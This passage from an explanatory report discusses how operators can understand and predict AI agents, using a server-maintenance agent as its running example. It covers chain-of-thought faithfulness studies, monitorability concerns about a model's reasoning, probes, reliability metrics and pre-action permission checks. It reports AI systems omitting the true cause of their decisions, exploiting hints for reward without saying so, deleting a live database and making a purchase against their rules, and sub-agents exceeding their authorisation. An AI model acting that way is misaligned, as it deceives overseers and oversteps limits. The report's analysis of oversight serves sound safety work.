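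A diagram governs behaviour only if engineers build the software from it or check the software against it. Otherwise it is documentation, which can go out of date like the page about the sensor alert.

The drawback is having to decide everything in advance. Ten independent on-off settings give 1,024 combinations, and somebody has to work out what the system should do in each, or show that most of them don't matter. Nobody can do this for every situation an AI agent will meet, but a company can define a few states that limit what the agent is allowed to do. The server-maintenance agent from the earlier examples could be in "read only", "may patch" or "may change permissions". Ordinary software would switch between these states and block everything the current one doesn't allow. In "may patch", the agent is still as hard to predict as before, but the operator knows that it won't grant anyone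 access to the customer database.

### A behaviour tree for the server agent

Behaviour trees, which game developers and robotics engineers use, can describe more complicated behaviour than a state diagram of the same size. Each endpoint of a tree is either a check, which tests whether something is true, or an action, which does something. The branches above the endpoints set the order in which they run. A *sequence* runs its items in order and fails as soon as one fails. A *fallback* also runs its items in order, but succeeds as soon as one succeeds. The program runs through the tree from the top repeatedly, and an action that needs more time reports that it is still running.

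A small tree for patching one server could look like this:

```
Patch one server (sequence)
  1. Check: the server is not on the skip list
  2. Get the patch onto the server (fallback)
       2a. Check: the server already has the patch
       2b. Action: install the patch
  3. Deal with the restart (fallback)
       3a. Check: the server does not need a restart
       3b. Restart now (sequence)
             Check: the standby server is healthy
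             Check: orders are below 50 a minute
             Action: restart the server
       3c. Action: ask the service operator for a time
  4. Confirm the result (fallback)
       4a. Check: customers can place orders
       4b. Action: alert the service operator
```

Suppose the program reaches order database 2 at 12:40, when customers are placing 220 orders a minute. The server is not on the skip list and lacks the patch, so the agent installs it. Step 3a then fails because the server needs a restart. In 3b the standby is healthy, but 220 is more than 50, so the sequence stops before the restart. The program moves on to 3c and sends the service operator a question, which she could have predicted that morning.

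She can also see what will not happen. If the agent lacks permission to install the patch, 2a and 2b both fail, so step 2 fails, and so does the whole run for that server. There is no branch in which the agent creates a second account with wider rights.

Reading the tree exposes mistakes before they cause trouble. This tree has at least two. First, nothing in it removes a server from the skip list, so the twelve checkout servers that an operator excluded during a sale would never be patched. Second, if the restart itself fails, 3b fails, and the program goes on to 3c, where it asks the operator for a convenient time to restart a server that is already down.

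How far the tree governs behaviour depends on its endpoints. If "install the patch" runs a fixed script, the operator can predict nearly everything. If it calls a language model with command-line access, the tree determines only when the model runs, and the model might create the second account during the "install" step. The company has to limit the model's permissions at each endpoint for the tree to be an accurate guide to what the system will do.

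Trees also become unreadable as they grow. This one has ten endpoints, but a tree with 900 would need a search tool, and the effect of moving one branch could depend on dozens of others. A tree doesn't cover situations its author left out, and the need to handle those is often the reason for using a language model.

### Modules

Designers can also split an agent into modules with defined roles. One module might propose commands, a second check them against the permission rules, and a third run them. An operator can then read what passes between the modules, such as proposals and refusals, and look for the module responsible if something goes wrong.

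The division between proposing and checking commands constrains the system only where software enforces it. If the module that proposes commands also has the password for running them, it can bypass the checker. Enforcement slows the agent, since every command waits for a check, and engineers have to do more work each time the agent needs a new kind of command.

MCAS also shows what a module diagram can leave out. It had a defined role and a simple rule, and its trouble came from an input it shared with other functions. The server agent might have a similar problem if the module that proposes actions and the module that checks them both read the same inventory. If the inventory wrongly lists a live server as retired, the first module proposes to wipe it and the second approves. The operator then mistakes their agreement for two independent checks. A useful module diagram therefore shows which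 data each module relies on, as well as which modules communicate.

### Plans and tool logs

An agent's plan is easy to read, but the agent may not follow it. Lou and colleagues argue that intermediate results redirect an agent as it works, so some uncertainty about its path remains until it finishes. Software can enforce a plan by stopping the agent at any step that isn't in it. The agent is then less able to handle surprises, and the operator has to approve a new plan each time one comes up.

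A tool log written by ordinary software reliably records which commands the agent ran and what they returned. But it covers only past actions and doesn't include the reasons for them. An operator who reads that the agent skipped order database 2 still has to guess whether it will skip order database 3.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text seems to provide the reasons that the log lacks. An operator can read that the agent skipped the database because the standby was unhealthy, and conclude that it will patch the next database if its standby is healthy.

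A system's written account of its actions keeps operators informed only if it reflects what produced those actions. The accounts given by early AI programs did. MYCIN, a medical expert system, drew its conclusions by applying written rules and explained itself by listing the rules it had applied. The National Academies note that such traces improved trust and insight, although they made poor explanations for people and could be far too long. But they could not misstate the system's reasoning, because the listed rules were the reasoning. A language model's text is not guaranteed to match its reasoning, because the computation takes place in the network and the text is one of its products.

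Researchers call reasoning faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives a definition in terms of three things: the prompt *P*, the written reasoning *C* and the answer *A*. In faithful reasoning, whatever in the prompt affects the answer does so by way of the text:

*P* → *C* → *A*

In unfaithful reasoning there is also a shortcut, *P* → *A*, that bypasses the text.

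Suppose the server agent has a note in its memory, "avoid order databases", which a colleague left months ago. The note makes it skip the database, but its reasoning mentions only the standby server. The operator repairs the standby and expects the agent to go ahead, and it skips the database again. The definition comes with three conditions, and the example shows what each of them asks:

- **Sufficiency:** the reasoning determines the answer. Would someone who had only the text about the standby arrive at "skip"?
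- **Completeness:** the reasoning captures everything in the prompt that affected the answer. Here it fails, because the note is missing.
- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning changes the answer. If the text said that the standby was healthy, would the agent still skip?

The example meets the first condition but not the second. Such text is convincing because the stated reason would justify the action.

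Researchers have several ways to test whether a model relies on its written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, or removed steps, to see whether the answer changed. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors to see whether the model continues from them, and relates the role of the reasoning to the task's difficulty. That link makes sense because a model can answer an easy question without intermediate steps, so the text may not affect its answer, but on a hard problem it may need the text to keep track of its work.

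A company can run another test itself. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factor presented as decisive in the model's reasoning and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. In a copy of the server environment, an analyst would make the standby healthy and run the agent again. If the agent still skips the database, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. The test takes minutes, but its result applies only to that decision, so the analyst would have to repeat it across many kinds of decision before an operator could rely on the agent's stated reasoning.

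### How often the reasoning leaves out the cause

Most measurements use hints. Experimenters ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the answers, such as a remark that an expert favours it. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the experimenters look for any mention of the hint in the model's reasoning.

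Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models that anyone can download and run, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in all. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 runs. The least faithful model acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of these cases, and the most faithful in 89.9 per cent. An earlier evaluation by Chen and colleagues (not the group behind the SAT model) found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

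The exact percentages depend on how acknowledgements are classified. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, but the gap between 40 and 90 per cent is too large to be explained by the choice of method. Training method and model family predicted faithfulness better than model size did, so an operator can't assume that a larger model's reasoning is more faithful.

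Operators often see only the final answer, and the answers left out the hint much more often than the reasoning did. In a keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the answers that followed. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation, that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, would account for at least part of the gap. Either way, a design that shows operators only the answer hides the text most likely to mention the real cause.

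The omissions are also selective. Cornish and Rogers, whose study Young describes, gave DeepSeek-R1 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of the harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of the helpful ones. If agents behave similarly, they will tend to mention influences that look suspicious in their reasoning and omit those that look like ordinary help, such as the old note about order databases.

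These tests used exam questions and puzzles with artificial hints, and a maintenance agent at work may do better or worse. They may also set a stricter standard than supervision needs. Baker and colleagues, also cited by Young, argue that incomplete reasoning can still be useful for monitoring, as long as signs of dangerous behaviour tend to show up in it. An operator can treat this reasoning like a tip from a colleague who is sometimes wrong. She should step in if it mentions deleting a backup, but she learns much less when it mentions nothing alarming.

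### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which describes a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning compared with its predecessors. Astra scored significantly lower on this measure than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. OpenAI based its concern that such models could evade monitoring largely on tests where it had instructed them to do so.

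The same company found that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The two findings are compatible because a model can misbehave less often while giving people fewer ways to notice when it does. This resembles the trade-off described earlier for reliable automation, in which there are fewer failures but operators give each one less attention. Here, however, even an attentive operator has less information to work with.

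The model's design caused a separate argument. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped Transformer. An ordinary Transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, passes its data through a stack of layers once for each piece of text it writes. A looped one passes the data through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation between one written word and the next. The safety experts Fortune interviewed feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until no readable steps remained. They did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

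OpenAI calls preserving this kind of monitoring a core goal of its research. A company that runs an agent can't control whether that effort succeeds. But whenever the model changes, the company can treat its earlier findings about the agent's reasoning as no longer valid and repeat its tests before operators rely on the agent's written reasoning again.

### Training for reasoning that people can check

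Developers can train models for faithful reasoning. *Position* points out that a test of faithfulness can also be a training target, so developers can reward the model when its behaviour changes in the way its stated reasons imply. Young reports that Wang and colleagues narrowed the gap between stated and actual reasoning by training for consistency in a similar way.

Ordinary training doesn't by itself make a model's stated reasoning faithful to how it reached its answer. Chen and colleagues found that rewarding a model for correct results improved faithfulness only modestly, and the improvement levelled off. When this training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. This is unsurprising, since the reward depended only on the answer, not on the accuracy of the model's explanation.

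Lyu and colleagues avoided the problem by having a model translate each question into a small program, which ordinary software then ran to get the answer. The program is an accurate record of how the software reached the answer, because the software did exactly what the program specified. The method doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning that nobody can write as a program, but much of server maintenance can be written as one. The agent could produce a script, and the company's software could run that script and nothing else. An operator who can read scripts would know every command in advance. She would not know why the agent chose them, and the agent could not change course halfway without submitting another script.

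### Internal activations

The numbers inside the network, called activations, are the computation itself, so all of the model's behaviour depends on them. They are also the hardest structure to read, because the model produces a vast quantity of them for every word and no single number means anything to a person.

Researchers read a model's activations with tools such as probes. A probe is a small program trained to detect one thing from the activations, such as whether the model's answer is correct. Young cites work that searched the activations for information about correctness that was missing from the model's written reasoning. If a probe finds this information, the researcher knows it is present but not whether the model used it. To find out, she would have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changed too.

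A researcher can spend a week on one such question, but an operator has three minutes for each agent and needs the answer in terms of servers and orders. Her company may not even have access to the activations if it rents the model from a provider that shows only text. Realistically, she could use at most an alarm built on a probe, such as a light that comes on when the model's internal state resembles the states that came before earlier mistakes.

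Such a light would have to be very accurate. As an invented example, suppose the agent takes 1,400 actions in a night, of which 7 are mistakes, and the probe catches 80 per cent of mistakes but also flags 5 per cent of sound actions. It would raise about 6 correct alarms and 70 false ones. Only about one alarm in thirteen would point to a real mistake, so an operator who checked them all would soon treat the light as she treats routine approval requests. The company would do better to have software use the probe to choose which entries people should check in the morning, when a false alarm takes a minute to check and interrupts nobody.

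The probe also has to be used with the model it was trained on. After an update, the same pattern of activations may mean something else, and the indicator light could keep showing that all is well while the probe detects nothing. Pilots of the 737 MAX had an alert that similarly appeared to be working but was not.

### Whether readable systems are less accurate

The National Academies observe that recent progress in AI has come largely from black-box techniques, which neither people nor machines can easily inspect. They also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that readable models need not be less accurate for high-stakes decisions, although many engineers assume that readable systems must perform worse.

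Her claim is most convincing where the data already comes in meaningful columns. Suppose the retailer wants to predict which servers the agent will fail to patch. It has each server's age, operating system, free disk space and number of failed patches. A black-box model might combine these in thousands of ways. A readable model might be a short list of rules:

- If the last two patches failed, assign a person.
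- Otherwise, if the server is an old database with less than 10 per cent free disk space, assign a person.
- Otherwise, leave it to the agent.

The retailer can test both on last year's records. If the rules catch as many failures with no more false alarms, the black box has no advantage to make up for being unreadable. The rules also let the operator correct for facts missing from the model's data, such as a disk replaced that morning. Even if the black box turns out slightly better, the retailer will have measured how much performance it would lose by choosing the readable rules, instead of assuming it.

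Language models are a different case because they have no readable alternative. No one has a short list of rules for reading a badly worded support ticket, working out which service the customer means, and writing the commands to repair it. The company has to choose between using an unreadable model and having people do the work.

However, that applies only to the part of an agent's job that needs language. Deciding whether a restart may go ahead at 12:40 requires a number of orders and a limit, and deciding whether an account may read the customer database requires a table of permissions. If the company also gives these decisions to the language model because it can handle them, the company loses readability and gains nothing. It could instead let the model interpret the ticket and draft the commands, and leave the restart rule and the permission table to ordinary software that both operators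 can read.

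## Making the system's behaviour predictable

The operators cannot tell what the language model that drafts the agent's commands will do by examining the model itself, so they have to predict it from the model's past behaviour and from the limits the company has set on it.

### Four kinds of prediction

An operator may want to predict four things, and a system can be easy to predict in one respect and hard in another.

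| What she predicts | Example from the server agent | What she can do with the prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The next action | It will restart order database 2 next | Stop the restart in time |
| The outcome | By 6 p.m. most servers will have the patch | Plan the evening shift |
| Where it will fail | The old databases will be left over | Assign people to them now |
| What it will never do | It will not give anyone administrator rights | Leave it unwatched for longer |

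An operator could predict an agent's failures without being able to predict its next command. For example, the agent might patch servers in a different order every night and still leave the same twelve unpatched. The operator might also know exactly which command comes next but not whether it will work.

### Predictable and legible motion

Robotics researchers have the most exact account of how people predict a machine's next action. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued that inferring a robot's movement from its goal and inferring its goal from its movement are opposite inferences that call for different motion. Motion is predictable if it is what someone working beside a robot arm expects when she knows the goal. It is legible if it lets her infer the goal quickly and confidently while the arm is still moving.

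Both definitions have a formula. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that people expect a robot to be efficient, so every movement has a cost *C*, such as its length. The lower the cost, the more predictable the movement:

predictability = exp(−*C*)

For legibility, the observer compares the possible goals as she watches. A goal becomes less probable the bigger the detour the robot would have made if it were heading there. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the score as

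legibility = ∫ *P*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *P*(*t*) is the probability she gives the true goal at time *t*, and *f*(*t*) is a weight that is larger at the start. The score is therefore an average of how sure she is of the right answer, in which early moments count for more.

The two properties conflict when the possible goals are close together. In an invented example, two cups stand 8 cm apart, and a robot hand starts 40 cm in front of the point midway between them. Its goal is the right-hand cup. It can go straight there, or it can bend outwards and pass 8 cm to the right of the centre line when it is halfway. Each centimetre of travel adds a penalty of one unit. The observer initially considers both cups equally likely, and she considers only the shortest remaining path to each. The legibility score is calculated from the start, middle and end of the movement, with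 weights of 3, 2 and 1.

| | Straight path | Bent path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 40.2 cm | 41.9 cm |
| Predictability, compared with the straight path | 1 | 0.18 |
| Probability of the right-hand cup at halfway | 69% | 95% |
| Legibility | 0.65 | 0.73 |

When a robot reaches for one of two cups, people who know which cup it is going for expect it to take a straight path. Halfway along that path, though, the robot could still plausibly end at the other cup. A bent path can make the goal clear to someone who doesn't know it, even though it looks odd to someone who does.

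Dragan and colleagues' experiments with people confirmed that legibility and predictability can conflict. In Dragan and Srinivasa's *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), exaggerating a robot's motion made it more legible in practice only while the motion stayed within a set distance of what people expected. Beyond that, the motion confused them, and they became less confident that they knew what the robot was doing.

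Roboticists still use both predictability and legibility as measures. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) scores predictability by how probable each step of a movement was, given the robot's real goal. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites studies in which legible motion conveyed the robot's intent better and led people to give more informative feedback.

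A software agent can reveal its goal through the order of its steps. Suppose the access operator sees the server agent list every account unused for 90 days. The agent might be about to delete those accounts or only counting them for a report. If it first opens a ticket titled "Quarterly count of unused accounts", she knows before the list appears that it is counting them. Someone who already knew the goal, though, would not have expected this extra step.

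*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning, describes a version of legibility for whole tasks. The person sees only part of what the system does, so the planner looks for a plan whose visible part leaves her with at most *j* possible goals, or with possible plans that differ from each other by no more than a distance *d*. With *j* = 1, what the access operator can see would be enough to rule out deletion.

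### Planning around what people expect

A planner can also treat surprise as one cost among others. It adds a penalty for each step that departs from what the person expects, and picks the plan with the lowest total:

total = cost + λ × number of departures

The weight λ (lambda) is how much extra cost the company will accept to avoid one surprise. Suppose the service operator expects the agent to follow the order in the maintenance handbook, and the agent has three plans for the night:

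| Plan | Hours | Departures | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the handbook | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | **8** |
| Swap one pair of steps | 7 | 1 | 7 | **7.5** | 9 |
| Reorder everything | 6 | 5 | **6** | 8.5 | 16 |

With no penalty for surprises, the agent reorders everything. If a surprise counts as half an hour of lost time, the agent makes one change, which saves an hour. If a surprise counts as more than an hour, the agent follows the handbook.

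The calculation is easy, but the planner needs a model of what the person expects. Dragan and Srinivasa call finding the right cost function for each observer a key challenge, even though they were only planning the motion of a robot arm. Two operators on the same shift may expect different things of the server agent. If the operators have read a shared handbook, the planner can count departures from it instead of modelling what each operator expects.

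The operator's expectations can also be wrong. If she expects the agent to restart a database whose standby has just failed, the agent should not restart it, even though this will surprise her. A sensible penalty on unexpected actions would make them rare, and the display would alert her to those that remain.

### Predicting a model's decisions from its beliefs

Operators can also try to anticipate an action by finding out what the system takes to be true. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether this works. The study gave language models 500 cases in each of three fields and asked 16 questions about each case. In one field, the models decided from a patient's records whether to test for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability, and others for a decision, such as whether to order the test or accept a bet at given odds.

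Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers to infer a single number, the model's degree of belief that the patient had the disease, and then used that number to predict its other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Less capable models were much harder to predict with this method. The most capable models also remained predictable when the researchers switched to a field or a way of framing decisions that they had not used to fit the predictions.

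Asking a capable model for a probability was a fairly good way to measure its belief. An operator might therefore ask the server agent how likely the standby is to take over, and compare the answer with the threshold in the agent's instructions. But Smolin and Wilder studied single yes-or-no decisions, and used a fitted statistical model, rather than a person, to make the predictions. An agent on a long job makes hundreds of choices, and each one changes the situation for the next.

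### Outcome consistency

The outcome of a task is easier to predict if the agent does equally well each time it is given that task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by running each task several times. If *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds, the task's score is (2*p* − 1)². Outcome consistency is the average score over all tasks.

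Two agents with the same success rate can be at opposite ends of this scale. Suppose both try ten tasks five times each:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Results | Always solves the same 6 tasks, never the other 4 | Solves every task in 3 of 5 runs |
| Success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Score per task | (2 × 1 − 1)² = 1 for six tasks and (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1 for four | (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04 for all ten |
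| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

Once the operator has learned which four tasks Agent A can't do, she can give them to people and rely on the agent for the rest. With Agent B she has to check everything. But if failures are easy to spot and do no harm, she can run Agent B again, and it will solve about 94 per cent of tasks within three attempts, assuming that each attempt is independent, while Agent A would never solve its four. Running it again doesn't help if a failed attempt has already done serious damage, such as deleting a database.

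An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so a high score doesn't show that an agent is competent. Using only five runs also makes an erratic agent look steadier than it is. If an agent had a 60 per cent chance of succeeding on every run, it would by chance succeed five times on some tasks and once on others, and its average score would be about 0.23 instead of 0.04.

Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether an agent takes the same steps each time, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. Someone reviewing a coding agent's work may care whether the steps are the same even when the result is always right. If the agent edits the login form before writing the tests one day and after writing them the next, the reviewer can't check its work against a fixed sequence.

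### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent plays an airline's customer service representative and can change bookings and issue refunds. They kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

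Success rates rose steadily over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Outcome consistency was low for every model, even though the researchers had switched off deliberate randomness wherever the provider allowed it. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action across runs but in a different order, so an operator could often guess which tools an agent would use but not when.

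Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. Part of the explanation may be that the formula also gives high scores to steady failure, and small models have more tasks they never solve. Either way, a company can't assume that a more capable model's results will be easier to predict. Smolin and Wilder found nearly the opposite for single decisions, with more capable models being more predictable. Both findings can be true because small differences early in a long job can change what an agent does later.

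Most models handled failed tools and changed data formats well, but several did noticeably worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning. An operator who has learned how the agent responds to "patch the order databases" may not know how it will respond to "bring the order databases up to date".

These results come from two sets of tasks, each run on one software setup. To find out how consistent its own agent is, a company would have to run its own tasks repeatedly in a copy of its systems.

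### Calibration and discrimination

An agent can help the operator predict failures by reporting how confident it is. For that to work, its average confidence has to match its success rate, and it has to be more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong.

The first property is calibration. To measure it, Rabanser and colleagues group tasks by the agent's stated confidence and find the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group. They then average the gaps, weighted by group size, and subtract the result from 1. The second property is discrimination. They pair every success with every failure and calculate the fraction of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success, which would be 0.5 if it were guessing.

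Suppose two agents each complete 7 of 10 tasks:

| | Agent C | Agent D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | 70% on every task | 60% on the 7 successes, 50% on the 3 failures |
| Calibration | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.57 |
| Discrimination | None, because every task looks the same | 1 |

Agent C is perfectly calibrated, but the operator can't tell from its figures which three tasks to check. Agent D's percentages are badly off, but she only has to check the tasks marked 50 per cent. A company can correct poor calibration from its own records, for instance by relabelling "60 per cent" as "nearly always right", but this can't correct poor discrimination because it doesn't change which tasks the agent was more confident about.

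In the tests, calibration was noticeably better in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Airline tasks may be easier to judge because there are fewer possible actions and the simulated customer's replies hint at whether things are going well.

Rabanser and colleagues call this group of measures "predictability", but the measures cover how well an agent judges its own work. The researchers asked for the agent's confidence only after it had finished a task. That can help an operator choose which work to review, but it comes too late to help her decide whether to give the agent the task.

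### Agents that overestimate themselves

In one experiment in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were somewhat better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't.

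The researchers then offered each model nine tasks in a row, which it could accept or decline. It earned a dollar for each task it solved and lost a dollar for each it failed. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them, and it could see its earlier results. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to decline about half of the tasks, and it made money. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. Even after seeing its failures, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time. The models' decisions were close to rational given those estimates, so the losses came mainly from the overestimates.

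The experiment closest to supervising an agent used 499 real software repair tasks, each with a budget of 70 tool calls. After every call, Barkan and colleagues asked the model how likely it was to succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the task. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others.

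For the Sonnet models, a rise in an agent's confidence from, say, 60 to 85 per cent was only weak evidence of success, because confidence also rose when the agent failed. An operator who saw such a rise would naturally take it as a reason to look elsewhere. The speed of the rise was somewhat informative, but a person supervising five agents is unlikely to notice it.

Newer models have since replaced the ones in this study, and Rabanser and colleagues' results suggest that calibration has improved. But they measured confidence after the models had finished their work, so their results don't show whether newer models still become overconfident partway through.

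### Forecasting failures from outside

A company can train a separate program to predict an agent's failures instead of asking the agent. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) calls such a program an assessor. It receives each question before the model does and estimates the chance that the model will answer correctly. If the estimate is too low, the question goes to a person or a different system.

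*PredictaBoard* scores a model and its assessor together. The company first chooses the highest error rate it will accept, and the score is the largest share of questions it can leave to the model without exceeding that rate. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent and there are 100 questions. If the model makes 4 errors on the 40 questions the assessor rates safest, and adding more questions would push the error rate above 10 per cent, the score is 40 per cent.

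Pacchiardi and colleagues paired each of 41 models with 12 simple assessors, 492 pairs in all, to predict which exam questions the model would answer correctly. Most assessors were only slightly better or worse than chance. The best reached a discrimination of about 0.7, which means that when they compared a question the model got right with one it got wrong, they ranked the two in the wrong order about three times in ten. The best pairs could leave a good share of the questions to the model at a 20 per cent error rate, but the share fell drastically at 10 per cent. The share was lower still when the assessors predicted results on a different set of questions from the one they had trained on.

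These assessors used only the wording of the question, so they were a baseline for other researchers to improve on. An assessor that also uses the model's internal activations might do better. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and an exam question is much simpler than a night of server maintenance. People do poorly at this kind of forecast too.

The retailer's short list of rules for predicting which servers the agent will fail to patch is also an assessor, and it can use more information than the wording of a request. The retailer could score the rules in the same way, by counting how many servers they allow it to leave to the agent while fewer than 2 per cent of patches fail.

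### A stated operating range

A company can also make failures easier to predict by stating the conditions in which it has tested the system. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim means something only if it comes with a definition of failure, the conditions it covers, and evidence from those conditions. "The agent patches 98 per cent of servers" has none of these. A usable claim might be that the agent patches 98 per cent of servers less than six years old without interrupting orders, when its inventory is less than a day old, and that the company measured this on 2,000 servers in August.

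The operator can use the second claim to make predictions. She knows it doesn't cover a nine-year-old database, so she has no particular reason to expect success there. If the model, its instructions or its tools change, she can't rely on the claim until somebody repeats the affected tests.

Someone or something also has to notice when the system leaves the range. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a self-driving car validated for certain weather and sensor conditions. On the road, the car must keep checking that those conditions hold and work out what follows if visibility drops. For the server agent, ordinary software can check the inventory's age before every batch and hand the batch to a person if the inventory is too old. Other conditions are harder to check. It is sensible to limit an agent that reads tickets to unambiguous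 ones, but no program can reliably test whether a ticket is unambiguous.

Pan and colleagues would count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the case to a person. If the company's statistics count such a handover as a failure, whoever tunes the agent has a reason to make it hand over less often.

### Checking actions before they happen

Tests can't show that an agent will never do something. An agent that breaks a rule in about 1 per cent of its actions would still get through 300 test actions without a violation about one time in twenty. At 1,400 actions a night, that rate would mean about 14 violations every night.

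A check that runs before each action can support a much stronger prediction. Pan and colleagues suggest writing the agent a standard operating procedure, like the one a company would give a junior operator. It lists the tools and targets the agent may use, the actions it must not take, when it must stop or ask for help, what it must verify, and which actions need a person's confirmation. The company then turns the procedure into permissions and checks that the agent cannot waive. Pan and colleagues recommend restricting the agent's authority like that of an untrusted account, however carefully the company has written its instructions.

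For the server agent, some of those checks could be:

- Refuse any command that grants administrator rights.
- Refuse a restart if the standby has not answered in the last minute.
- Refuse a third restart of the same service within an hour.
- Hold any deletion until the access operator confirms it.

The third rule needs a record of earlier actions, because each restart might look harmless on its own.

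A check blocks only the actions its rules describe. For example, a rule that blocks commands to delete a database table may still allow a command that overwrites every row with blanks, which has the same effect. The operator can confidently predict that the agent won't use the delete command, but can predict that it will never destroy the data only if the rule also covers the other ways to do so. Removing the agent's permission to change the table would make that second prediction safe, but it would also prevent legitimate changes.

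### A written specification

Programs cannot enforce some reasonable instructions, such as "Tell the operator about anything unusual". A written specification covers such cases by describing how the system should act, and the developer or the company trains or instructs the model to follow it. Some developers write one for a whole model and call it a constitution.

A specification helps the operator only if she can work out from it what the agent will do in a particular case. She can't tell from "Restart services responsibly" whether the agent will restart order database 2 at 12:40, but she can from "Do not restart a service that is taking more than 50 orders a minute; ask the service operator for a time." The specification also has to rank rules that can conflict. If the patch is due by 6 p.m. and orders stay above 50 a minute, the agent must miss the deadline or break the restart rule,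 and without a ranking the operator can't predict which. The company can easily test a draft by giving two operators the same ten cases and asking each to write down what the agent should do. Where they disagree, the text is probably unclear.

Even a clear rule supports a prediction only as far as the model follows it. Rabanser and colleagues measured this on the airline tasks. Another model, GPT-4o, read the record of each conversation and looked for four kinds of violation:

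- changing or cancelling a booking without authorisation
- charging or refunding the wrong amount
- skipping the identity check
- letting a customer talk the agent out of a policy

Recent models broke these rules much less often than older ones, and each provider's most capable models did best. Wrong amounts were the most common violation for every model. They often result from miscalculation, so part of the improvement may have come from better arithmetic. GPT-4o may have missed some violations or reported false ones.

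A low average can hide the cases an operator most needs to foresee. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, counting a minor violation as 0.25 and a serious one as 1. An agent that breaks a minor rule in one task out of 20 therefore gets the same score as one that does serious harm in one task out of 80. For this reason, they leave safety out of their overall reliability score and report it separately.

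AI systems have also broken rules outside the laboratory. In 2025 the AI assistant of Replit, a company that makes programming tools, deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it. OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the required confirmation from the user. Both rules were simple enough for software to enforce, by denying Replit's assistant permission to delete the database and by holding Operator's payment until the user agreed.

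Delegation can weaken a specification further. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents passed work down a chain of other agents. In some of these arrangements, agents in longer chains completed more of the work but exceeded their authorisation more often. The server agent hands batches to sub-agents, so testing it alone could make its rules look more dependable than they are. The retailer would have to test the rules with as many levels of sub-agents as the server agent uses at night.

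## Weighing capability against predictability

Rules that make an agent easier to predict can also forbid plans that would have worked. A company may therefore have to choose between an agent that completes more tasks and one whose behaviour operators can predict.

### Why a better planner is harder to foresee

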